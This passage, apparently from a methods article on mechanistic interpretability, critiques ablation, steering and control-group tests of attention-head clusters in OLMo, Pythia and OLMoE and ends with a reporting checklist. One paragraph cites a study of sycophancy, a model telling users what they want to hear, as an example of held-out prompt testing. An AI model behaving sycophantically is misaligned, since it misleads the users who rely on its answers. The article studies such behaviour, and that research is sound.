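| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
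| OLMo 1B, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, ordinary, selected inputs | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
| OLMoE, ordinary, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Clustering all the ordinary text together revealed no useful structure, so Xu divided the inputs into four sets according to which subnetworks they used. In one set of 637 inputs, the clusters matched known types of head better than in any of ten random divisions of the data. Removing the 22 heads in a cluster from this set had a much larger effect on the model's predictions than removing random heads. But the predictions improved rather than worsened, and they improved most on inputs outside the set.

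A test that measured only the size of the effect would have accepted this group. The result is good evidence against the claim that the heads support the model's predictions on these inputs, though the heads could still be a real inhibitory group. The loss before removal was very high, at 4.20 on the selected inputs and 7.65 on the others. If the model was often confidently wrong, almost any damage that made it less confident would have lowered the loss, which may be why removing random heads lowered it too.

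The result of a test also depends on which measure is used. Xu recommends relying mainly on the right token's logit, partly because removing the Pythia cluster on ordinary text lowered that logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05, which Xu takes as a sign that later layers compensate. But the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit, so that logarithm must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the fall in the right token's logit was therefore shared by its competitors and made little difference to the prediction. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent is better evidence of harm. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures and, when the measures disagree, trusting the difference between two logits most.

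The same problem affects the OLMoE result. On the selected inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Xu counts this as another effect in the wrong direction, but under the study's own criteria, removing a useful group should lower that logit. The loss improved because the competing logits fell further.

Five random sets are also too few for precise claims. Even if the chosen cluster were just another random set, it would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. Dividing by the spread of only five results can exaggerate differences between tests. The OLMo cluster was 36 standard deviations above the random sets on ordinary text and 1.8 above them on the synthetic test, even though its effect on the loss was smaller on ordinary text.

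Xu also followed the models through training and found more mismatches between what heads attend to and what happens when they are removed. Early in Pythia's training, a set of heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo, removing the heads that later attend to the first token reduced accuracy well before they developed that attention pattern.

### Compensation and unusual activations

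Later components may compensate for a missing member, which can distort all these tests. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a member that contributes 3 to the output lowers it by only 0.9. Comparing with random groups doesn't fully solve this, because a group with dedicated backups may have more of its effect hidden than a random group. Researchers can hold the later components at their original values to measure the member's direct effect, or remove the suspected backups before measuring the member again.

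An intervention may also put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Setting a head's output to zero is a common example, since later components may depend on its usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages from sentences with the same structure but unrelated names. Substituting activations from real prompts usually keeps each member within its normal range, though the combination may still be unusual. Constant-total swaps can cause the same problem, because an activation of 4 may be normal for one feature but far outside the range of another.

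Strong steering makes failed swaps harder to interpret. Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default, but most successful swaps used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. At 20, an attempt to change the answer from Ohio's capital to Oklahoma's produced a fragment of computer code. Factors of 50 to 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes. In 30 observations, no swap succeeded when the KL divergence between the original and steered outputs was 12 or more. A failed swap at that level is weak evidence against the group because it may reflect general disruption.

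### New prompts and the spread of results

The most demanding test is to repeat the others on prompts that were not used to form the group. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It reports that the joint effect of removing the same ten heads was 0.96 times the sum of their individual effects on one kind of sycophantic prompt, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum on two others. Someone who tested only the first kind would have concluded that the heads act independently.

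The new prompts should vary everything the label is meant to cover. For a "Texas" group, they should include several Texas cities and questions about things other than capitals. The researcher also needs to choose the steering strength, layers and combination of groups beforehand. Birardi and Paulo chose the best combination separately for each pair of states, but noticed that the same combination often worked for a given target state whatever the source state. They could therefore have chosen it using half the source states and tested it on the rest.

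A group can raise the output on some prompts and lower it on others, and these effects can cancel in the average. Reports of the average effect should therefore include the standard deviation and the share of prompts with each sign. A large spread is evidence against giving the group a general label, although the group may still be a good explanation of the output on particular prompts. Even consistent results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

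### What to report beside a grouped diagram

A paper that publishes a grouped diagram should report:

- every member's activation and signed contribution, with the group's net and gross totals
- the effects of removing members singly, by sign and together, in raw units, and what replaced their activations
- the result of at least one swap at a constant total, and the scale used for the activations
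- the number of matched control groups, how they were matched, how many attempts each had, and the spread of their effects
- the results on new prompts, including their spread and how often each member was active
- the strengths, layers and groupings that the researchers tried before choosing the published ones
- how much of the influence on the answer the published figure leaves out
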